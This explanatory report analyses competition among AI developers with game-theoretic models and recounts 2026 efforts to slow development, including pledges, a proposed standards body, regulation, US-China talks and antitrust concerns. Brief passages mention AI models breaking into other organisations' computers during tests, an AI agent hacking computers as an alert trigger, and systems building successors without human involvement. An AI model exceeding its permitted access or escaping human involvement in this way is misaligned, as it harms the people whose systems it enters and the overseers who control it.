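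In this example, the competitor, Alder, values caution as much as Larch does. Each company can be cautious and finish its safety work before deploying a model, or it can race and deploy at once. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each company in two games, taking into account profit, reputation and the danger of a disaster.

| What the companies do | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
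| Both are cautious | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races and the other is cautious | 3 for the racer, 0 for the cautious company | 5 for the racer, 0 for the cautious company |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Larch, each get 4 if both are cautious and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Mutual caution is therefore the best outcome for both. If p is the probability that Alder will be cautious, Larch can expect 4p from caution and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so caution is the better choice only when p is more than two-thirds. If Larch is only 60 per cent sure of Alder, it will race, although it wants mutual caution and thinks Alder will probably be cautious. If Alder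 reasons the same way, both race and each gets 2 instead of 4.

A company that thinks it is the more careful of the two needs to trust its rival even more. If Larch believes that Alder's system would be especially dangerous, being cautious while Alder races might be worth −2 to Larch instead of 0, and Larch would have to be 80 per cent sure that Alder would hold back before doing so itself. According to the course provider AI Safety Fundamentals, a developer that fully understands the risks may still cut corners because it expects its own deployment to be less dangerous than its rival's, and the rival may respond by cutting more corners.

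In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Alder is cautious with probability p, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, to Larch, and caution is worth 4p. Racing is worth more for every p, so Larch will race even if it is certain that Alder will be cautious, and trust alone does not help. A penalty can help. Suppose inspectors catch racers with probability q and fine them F. Racing against a cautious rival is then worth 5 − qF, and mutual caution is worth 4, so mutual caution holds only if qF is at least 1. A fine of 4 is enough if inspectors catch one racer in four, but if they catch only one in ten, the fine has to be 10.

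With a penalty of that size, the companies still need some trust in each other, because Larch would rather race than be the only cautious one. If the expected penalty is 1.5, for example, caution is better for Larch only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that Alder will be cautious too. The expected penalty must exceed 2 for caution to be better whatever Alder does.

Repetition can deter racing, as a fine can. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability w, and that once one company races, the other will race in every later round. Constant caution is then worth 4/(1 − w), while racing is worth 5 now and 2 in every later round, or 5 + 2w/(1 − w). Caution is worth at least as much as racing when w is one-third or more. The threat of retaliation deters racing only if each company can see what the other has done and no single round decides the whole contest.

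### Which game developers are in

In a Stag Hunt, developers mainly need good evidence of one another's intentions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, such evidence doesn't make racing less attractive, so somebody has to change the payoffs. If developers mistake a Stag Hunt for a Prisoner's Dilemma, they may race only because each assumes the others must. If they made the opposite mistake, they would rely on pledges that nobody has a reason to keep.

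*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that the only equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate. In that situation nobody gains by changing course alone, although everyone would be better off if they all agreed to hold back. Extra computing power brings an advantage for as long as competitors are advancing. Companies and governments also tend to see falling behind as a certain and immediate loss, and a catastrophe as only a possible one. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes him as an example of the arms-race view that it disputes.

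A greater danger may not make developers more cautious. A competitor usually has more reason to wait when a mistake would do more harm, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this reason disappears when a catastrophe would strike every competitor, whoever caused it. Each competitor then faces the same loss whether it deploys early or waits, so the loss doesn't affect its choice, and they all deploy early however bad the catastrophe would be. This argument holds only if waiting would leave the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. A company that could lower that chance by waiting would still have a selfish reason to wait.

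*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that whether developers race depends on the level of risk. In its model, two firms keep adjusting how fast they develop AI, and each can see the other's progress. Knowledge of how to make AI safe grows at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

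Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks as its rival becomes more capable. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a constant rate of disaster, λ, and find three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. The firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together.
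- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both, which makes pacing easier to sustain. But the firms count only their own profits, so they may prefer to race at a level of risk the public would find intolerable.

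Developers may also disagree about the danger. Karnofsky remarks that many participants do not believe in the risks or do not care about them. Such companies would prefer a race to shared caution, so reassuring them about their rivals would not make them cautious.

### The value of being first

The advantage of deploying first can determine which game two companies are in. In *AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each deploy a system now or test it privately and deploy later. A safe system brings a profit of 1 in each period, which the firms share if both have deployed. An unsafe system costs its developer L in liability, and the developer then withdraws it. If one firm deploys a safe system first and the other follows, the first keeps a market share k of more than half.

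For example, suppose the firms' systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. Private tests always find the fault, L is 5, and both periods count equally. If both firms wait, each expects half of 0.8, or 0.4. If both deploy at once, each expects half of 0.8 − 0.2 × 5, or −0.1, in the first period, and 0.3 in total. A firm that deploys alone expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.8k in the second, while the firm that waited expects 0.8(1 − k).

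If the first firm to deploy keeps 70 per cent of the market, deploying alone is worth 0.36 and waiting while the other firm deploys is worth 0.24, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Choi and colleagues call a race in this game "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out. If the first firm keeps 80 per cent, the values are 0.44 and 0.16, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the first firm would keep less than 62.5 per cent, neither firm has a reason to deploy early.

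Choi and colleagues find that a race to the bottom also becomes more likely as the two systems become more alike. Being first is valuable mainly when the rival's system is also safe, because an unsafe one would not be much competition. Competition can also lead too few firms to deploy. When private tests are poor, each firm may wait for the other to deploy and reveal whether the technology is safe. The model assumes that withdrawing an unsafe system ends the harm, which a developer could not count on after publishing the system's weights.

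### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

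A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team might have high enmity without disliking its rival, because it expects the rival to misuse the technology. When µ is large, skill largely decides the race, so a team gains little by neglecting safety.

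Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es to it. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when es/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses safety s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ/(en) exceeds 1. With three teams, full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, safety is two-thirds and the chance of disaster is one-third.

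Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and weight of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
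| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams or giving skill more weight never makes the outcome worse. Adding a team usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, with enmity e = 0.5 and skill weight µ = 4, adding a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 3.1 per cent.

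The model makes the strong assumptions that one team wins everything and that only that team's system can cause a disaster. It also assumes that every reduction in safety makes a team faster, although in practice a system that keeps failing may slow its developer down. Teams in the model choose their level of safety once and cannot make agreements. Rivals now catch up within months, so it is doubtful that any developer would win everything, which weakens the motive to be first. But several developers could then each cause a disaster, a danger the model leaves out.

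### What rivals know about one another

In every row of the table, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. If they know everything, the danger depends on Δ, the leading team's margin over the second. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the second team. These values are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that safe without tempting its rival to overtake. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while a leader with a margin of 1 takes no risk.

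Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. By 2026, developers could compare their models on public tests, and Amodei estimated that American companies were a few months apart. Of the three cases, the present is therefore closest to the one in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities and the margins are small.

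Some experimental evidence also suggests that people take risks when they can see they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in the race affected how safely they played. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) replays a race of this kind with language models as the players and describes the rules. In each round, a player advances 1 step by developing safely, which has a cost, or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely, which raises that player's own risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader wins a prize. The finding about race position came from an analysis that the experimenters had not preregistered. The players also endangered only themselves, unlike AI developers.

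Taken alone, Armstrong and colleagues' result supports keeping capabilities secret, though they warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If a firm can hide its internal capabilities for a time L, it can race during that time without provoking a response and gain a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If g is one half, six months of secrecy allow a lead equal to three months' work at full speed. When risk is intermediate and has a low enough ceiling, pacing holds only if the period of secrecy is short, but when risk is high, pacing can hold however long that period is.

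The two models reach different conclusions because competitors can use the information differently in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot reward or punish one another, so a team can use knowledge of its rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, and the threat of this discourages cheating. Publishing capabilities is therefore probably more dangerous when developers have no understanding to enforce, and more useful when they do.

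A developer could let outsiders confirm that it had finished its safety tests without revealing how far ahead it was. METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration, by contrast, gave rivals information about capabilities, and a worried rival might have taken it as a reason to hurry.

### Harm to other people

A developer can estimate the danger of its system correctly and still take more risk than the public would want, if it counts only its own losses. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay more than that, even if a court orders it to, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. The release looks profitable to the company, although it imposes an expected loss of at least $9 billion on others.

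Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI can harm people who never bought it, as a car with faulty brakes can hit a pedestrian. It may also harm future generations, who cannot sue. Economists call such harms external costs. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain by reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and customers' choices have made neglecting safety more expensive for drug companies. AI companies' customers find it hard to tell how safe a complex model is, so they cannot put the same pressure on developers.

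Caring about other people does not always remove the incentive to build a dangerous system. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone who must decide whether to call off the largest model yet, which they think has a 1 per cent chance of threatening humanity's survival. Even if they valued humanity's future as highly as ten of their own careers, their expected loss from that risk would be only a tenth of a career, while they might lose most of a career by calling off the project.

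A release also benefits people outside the company, which can make the company too cautious. In Choi and colleagues' model of a single firm, customers gain $C for every $1 of profit, and an unsafe system does total harm D. The liability that gives the firm the right incentive is D/(1 + C). If customers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should pay for half the harm, because it receives only half the benefit. For the $1 trillion disaster, that is $500 billion, still five times what the company could pay.

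Competition adds to the effect of external costs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models N AI companies ("labs") passing through a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any lab would destroy the value of every lab, but each counts only its own loss. Labs also compete for a commercial prize, which those that finish early are more likely to win.

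Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard of catastrophe before a lab will accept the delay. Labs acting together require a reduction of r, the monthly rate at which they discount future income. A racing lab requires Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, a racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 per cent, some 33 times what labs acting together require.

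In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they chose one speed to maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6 per cent. Removing only the contest for the prize lowers the chance to 12 per cent, while making each lab count all the hazard it creates lowers it to 33 per cent. The chance is 53 per cent with two racing labs and 81 per cent with four. If a single lab slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

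The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing how the two motives reinforce each other, since a lab that ignores most of the harm it could cause has less reason to hold back from pursuing the prize.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that risk rises with the number of competitors. In their model, firms racing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and an industry split into more firms puts more of its resources into speed. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

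### Five conditions for cooperation in 2026

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, identify five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety:

- High trust: each developer is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: mutual caution is worth a lot to all of them.
- Low exposure: a developer loses little by being cautious while others race.
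- Low advantage: a developer gains little by racing while others are cautious.
- Shared downside: a race is bad for everyone in it.

The last four correspond to the payoffs in the two games. In the Stag Hunt, improving any of them by one point lowers the confidence Larch needs from two-thirds to one-half.

The evidence on whether developers can trust each other is mixed. Fudenberg and Koh report that in 2026 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow the development of AI capabilities, and that more than 1,300 people signed an open letter asking the American government to support work on the necessary tools. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are stronger evidence than these statements. But earlier that year Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, so a rival would have reason to ask it for more than a promise.

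OpenAI and Anthropic could both benefit from a joint delay, because each needs time to stop its models breaking into other organisations' computers during tests. The delay would also give software companies more time to repair flaws.

A developer seems to run little risk of being overtaken by rivals during a short pause like those of 2026. The risk would be much higher during a year-long pause, because rivals are only months behind.

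The advantage of racing is harder to judge. Askell and colleagues expect close competition to make cooperation harder, because a small gain in speed can change who leads. AI that helps with research could make even a short lead valuable, since a company with a better model can build the next one faster. But Askell and colleagues also note that later entrants to a market often do better than the first company, partly because they can learn from its research. If a rival can copy most of an advance within months, the first developer may gain little by neglecting safety.

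The Hugging Face breach made it easier to see that developers share some of the harm from accidents. OpenAI had to interrupt its training, and an accident at one company can bring investigations and stricter rules for the others. Even a selfish developer therefore has some reason to want its rivals to be careful. But a company could survive an accident that killed many outsiders, and its directors would then have lost much less than the victims.

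## How developers could hold back together

Developers that want to slow down together could use anything from an informal promise to a treaty with inspectors. More binding agreements are usually harder to reach. In 2026, company heads and governments were discussing several of these options.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

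*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argues that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step without waiting for other developers.

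*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They committed to much less than the whole plan. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply was a full endorsement. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under Musk's version, companies could keep using their best models internally to build better ones, the activity that worried Amodei most.

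President Trump refused to slow development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he also said that "whoever wins AI wins".

Developers kept releasing new models during the autumn. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to slow development but continued to release frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it announced its pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan.

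### Promises that depend on other companies

A company can promise to hold back if its rivals do. It gives up little by promising this, because it need not act unless they do. But such promises can fail even if everyone keeps them. For example, if Larch promises to stop training larger models once Alder has stopped, and Alder promises to stop once Larch has, both can carry on without breaking their promises.

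With more companies, the result can depend on a single one. Suppose five companies would stop once they saw 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others stop, respectively. The first stops by itself, which leads the second to stop, and so on until all five have stopped. If the first company needed to see one other stop, none would stop, even though each would be willing to if the other four did.

Companies could avoid the risk of stopping alone by signing a pledge that takes effect only when a stated number have signed. Treaties often work this way, but a high threshold can keep them from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and it has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified it. A pledge that needed only the four largest AI companies would be easier to bring into effect, but would leave the rest free to race.

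Once the pledge is in force, each member has to be able to check that the others are complying. Anyone can see a public release, but a company would need evaluators or records of chip use to learn whether a rival has stopped training or is using a new model internally. Companies outside the pledge aren't bound by it, and they can also undo it if its members promised to hold back only while everyone did. Anthropic's current policy has this weakness, since one careless competitor can release the company from a duty to delay.

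The closest thing to a success in 2026 came when Anthropic committed unconditionally to admitting evaluators and OpenAI matched the commitment the same day. A company gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by pausing for a long time, so this is only weak evidence that companies would match one another's pauses.

No such exchange has followed on a full pause. Amodei calls one "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He also objects that a pause would delay AI's benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. If the last two reasons are enough for him, no promise from China or OpenAI would change his position. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, repeats the writer Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. A conditional promise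 would at least show whether a company's rivals are what stops it from pausing.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made a more drastic conditional promise in its 2018 Charter. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years as a typical trigger, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

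OpenAI's promise would remove a competitor from the race. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival project was careful enough and close enough to success, and to judge this well it would need to see the rival's unreleased models. The clause is also hard to apply in a close race. If a rival a few months ahead has even odds of succeeding within two years, OpenAI's own odds are probably similar, so it could reasonably deny that it has fallen behind. If the rival had made the same promise, each could expect the other to give way. Developers outside the arrangement would keep racing, now against two companies working together.

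OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause, and it competed hard with Anthropic throughout 2026. The Charter states the company's own principles and is not a contract with its rivals, so they would struggle to enforce it.

### A shared standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body to test frontier models. By mid-September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), which draws on a CNN report.

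Hassabis's template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its members pay for it, and a federal agency supervises it. FINRA has power because the law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join. If AI companies set up a similar body without such a law, it could expel a developer whose model failed a test, but the developer could still sell the model.

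A shared testing body would let companies check one another without revealing secrets to competitors, because each would show its model to the body's staff instead. The body, rather than the company with the most to gain from a release, would judge whether a model was dangerous. It would still have to confirm that customers received the model it had tested, and one flawed test could lead it to approve unsafe models from every developer.

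Musk suggested that companies test each other's models before release. His list included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies, so his proposal reached further than Hassabis's American-led body. Competitors have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and they would learn a good deal about the models they tested.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation in Washington, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing cannot change companies' behaviour by itself. She thinks it also needs measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix the faults and a clear division of responsibilities. The talks reported in September concerned testing. It was still undecided whether a failed test would stop a release, a question that matters more to the public.

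### Binding national rules

A national law can reach developers who would never join a voluntary scheme. Amodei gave this as the main advantage of regulation over agreements among companies, in a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes. In November he proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists:

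- Developers must assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before general release. They must disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or an approved third party must test and audit developers. The authorities can block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to society is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators get access close to that of employees.
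- A developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency can extend the wait.
- The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards fall short of the standard for its level of ability.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. If each generation of models halved the time needed to build the next, four generations might take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, or 225 days in all. A 75-day wait before each one, with no progress in the meantime, would raise the total to 525 days. The wait would add about 63 per cent to the time for the first generation but make the fourth take six times as long, so it would slow development most when development is fastest. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would raise the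 total only to 281 days. In practice, staff and older models would keep working during either wait, so the effect would be smaller.

To enforce the wait, a regulator would need to know when the company finished training, which models its researchers were using, and whether the new model was much more capable than the last. A company could avoid the wait by describing a large advance as a small one. Evaluators inside the company could notice this more easily than an agency that only tests finished products.

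Mowshowitz supports most of these ideas but doubts they are strong enough. He argues that a company determined to game a mandatory risk report could probably do so, and Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and another for its own use. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries about giving officials too much power. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks Amodei proposes letting a regulator shut down AI development but doesn't explain who would control the regulator. Publishing the reasons for each decision and allowing appeals would address some of that worry, but appeals would give a dangerous model more time unless the block stayed in force during them.

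No American law yet grants these powers. OpenAI supports the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to admit outside evaluators. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In November he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Supporters of regulation also want different things. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for pausing advanced development and banning superintelligence, which goes well beyond Amodei's principles.

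### Agreements between states

National laws do not apply abroad, so a government may still face a foreign rival that is about to deploy a dangerous system. If the government is at least 75 per cent sure that the rival will be able to do so within two years, it can accept this and hope that the rival takes enough care. It can also threaten sanctions, sabotage or an attack, at the risk of war, or negotiate an agreement with the rival before anyone deploys.

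Such an agreement would need at least two parts. First, neither state would deploy a system until it had shown that the system behaved as intended. Second, the two states would agree in advance on what anyone could use the system for. They would probably agree easily on medical research and clean energy, but less easily on fundamental physics, because the same research might lead to new weapons. The first part has a more basic problem, which is that nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe.

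States could let each other check compliance by declaring their data centres, announcing large training runs in advance and admitting inspectors. Russia and the United States inspected each other's nuclear forces under the New START treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of private factories. States could also design chips so that certain work needed both sides' permission, as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. A single joint laboratory, like the particle physics centre CERN, would make checking easier because every member would already be inside it, but each state would first have to give up its own project and prove that it had done so.

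The American and Chinese governments have attempted something much smaller. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but left limits on chip exports out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing confirmed both measures but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

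Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree which ones to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was one likely trigger for an alert. On 17 November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

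Later that week Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the understanding would not affect the two countries' competition, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November.

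Neither the incident channel nor the military understanding requires a developer to hold back a model. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, though he saw some value in talks for building confidence. The channel could also give both governments evidence about accidents, which they would need before negotiating limits.

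### Competition law

American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint slowdown could break this law because courts might see it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that competition lawyers have the same concern.

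On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Huamani reported that their case relies on the public statements of 12 September and the July letter. Agreeing publicly with an essay seems weak evidence of a deal, but winning plaintiffs in such cases can recover three times their losses, which may make company lawyers cautious.

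Competition authorities punish agreements about quality as well as prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would be agreeing to do more for safety rather than less, but a court would still have to decide whether the safety gain was real and whether the companies needed a joint agreement to achieve it.

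The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects a more lenient antitrust test and can limit damages to the actual loss, but the law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. It recommends involving the government and perhaps seeking a new exemption. Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting.

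Whether developers need protection from antitrust law to hold back together may depend on the measure. Each company can give evaluators access or delay its own model without making an agreement with a rival. But companies probably do need protection if they want to promise each other that nobody will train a larger model before a certain date. A law that set the same date for all of them would avoid the problem, because each would be following the law rather than an agreement with competitors.

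Companies also face legal pressure to hold back. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, by the end of November Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX were being sued to make them stop developing AI.

### Outsiders, open weights and cheating

Even a lawful agreement could fail because of a developer outside it. If five companies withhold a hacking model and a sixth sells one, the five can press it to withdraw the model or ask a government to intervene. If the sixth publishes the weights, nobody can undo the release, and the five lose most of their reason to withhold theirs. Leading open-weight models have been only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so an agreement that left out their developers might not delay a given ability by more than that. Members could reasonably demand stricter tests before anyone publishes weights than before a company sells access to a closed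 model.

Members who all promise to withhold dangerous models may also disagree about which ones are dangerous, as even specialists have done over biological weapons. A measurable criterion, such as the computing power used in training, is easier to agree on, but a model that used less can still be more dangerous. With a fixed wait after training, nobody has to prove danger first, but members would still need to agree which models were advanced enough to require one.

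Inspectors also have to discover cheating early enough for the other members to respond. Suppose a secret project takes six months, and inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each month. They have a 47 per cent chance of finding it before it succeeds (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). If the other members need two months to respond, inspectors must find it within four months, and the chance falls to 34 per cent. A monthly chance of 25 per cent would raise that to 68 per cent.

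The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments learned how big the programme was mostly from scientists who defected years later. A state that cheated on an AI agreement might gain even more from a few hidden years, because it could use each secret model to help build the next.

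Members can protect themselves by staying ready to resume development quickly. But a company that keeps its chips, data and staff ready to resume looks much like one that is preparing to cheat, so members would need a way to tell the two apart.

### Whether coordination entrenches the leaders

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules would protect them from competition. The American Conservative argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply, which would create a cartel benefiting Anthropic. The article says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years for its evaluation work. If the figure is right, a newcomer that had to buy something comparable would need $200 million a year. Le Pogam similarly expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules and shut others out.

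One reply is that Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A start-up that builds a hospital scheduling tool on someone else's model would have no waiting period and no resident evaluators. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would lose this exemption and face all the requirements just as it became a serious competitor. Governments could reduce the expense by paying evaluators from a common fund, which would also make the evaluators more independent of the companies they assess.

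The type of limit also affects whether a leader keeps its lead. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower. If both must stop at a fixed level of ability, the follower can catch up by reaching that level. If both must halve their pace, the follower needs 12 months instead of six to reach the leader's present position. Waiting periods slow everyone down in this way, so they may preserve a lead that a fixed ceiling would remove. Critics therefore have a better case against waiting periods than against safety standards that every company can eventually meet.

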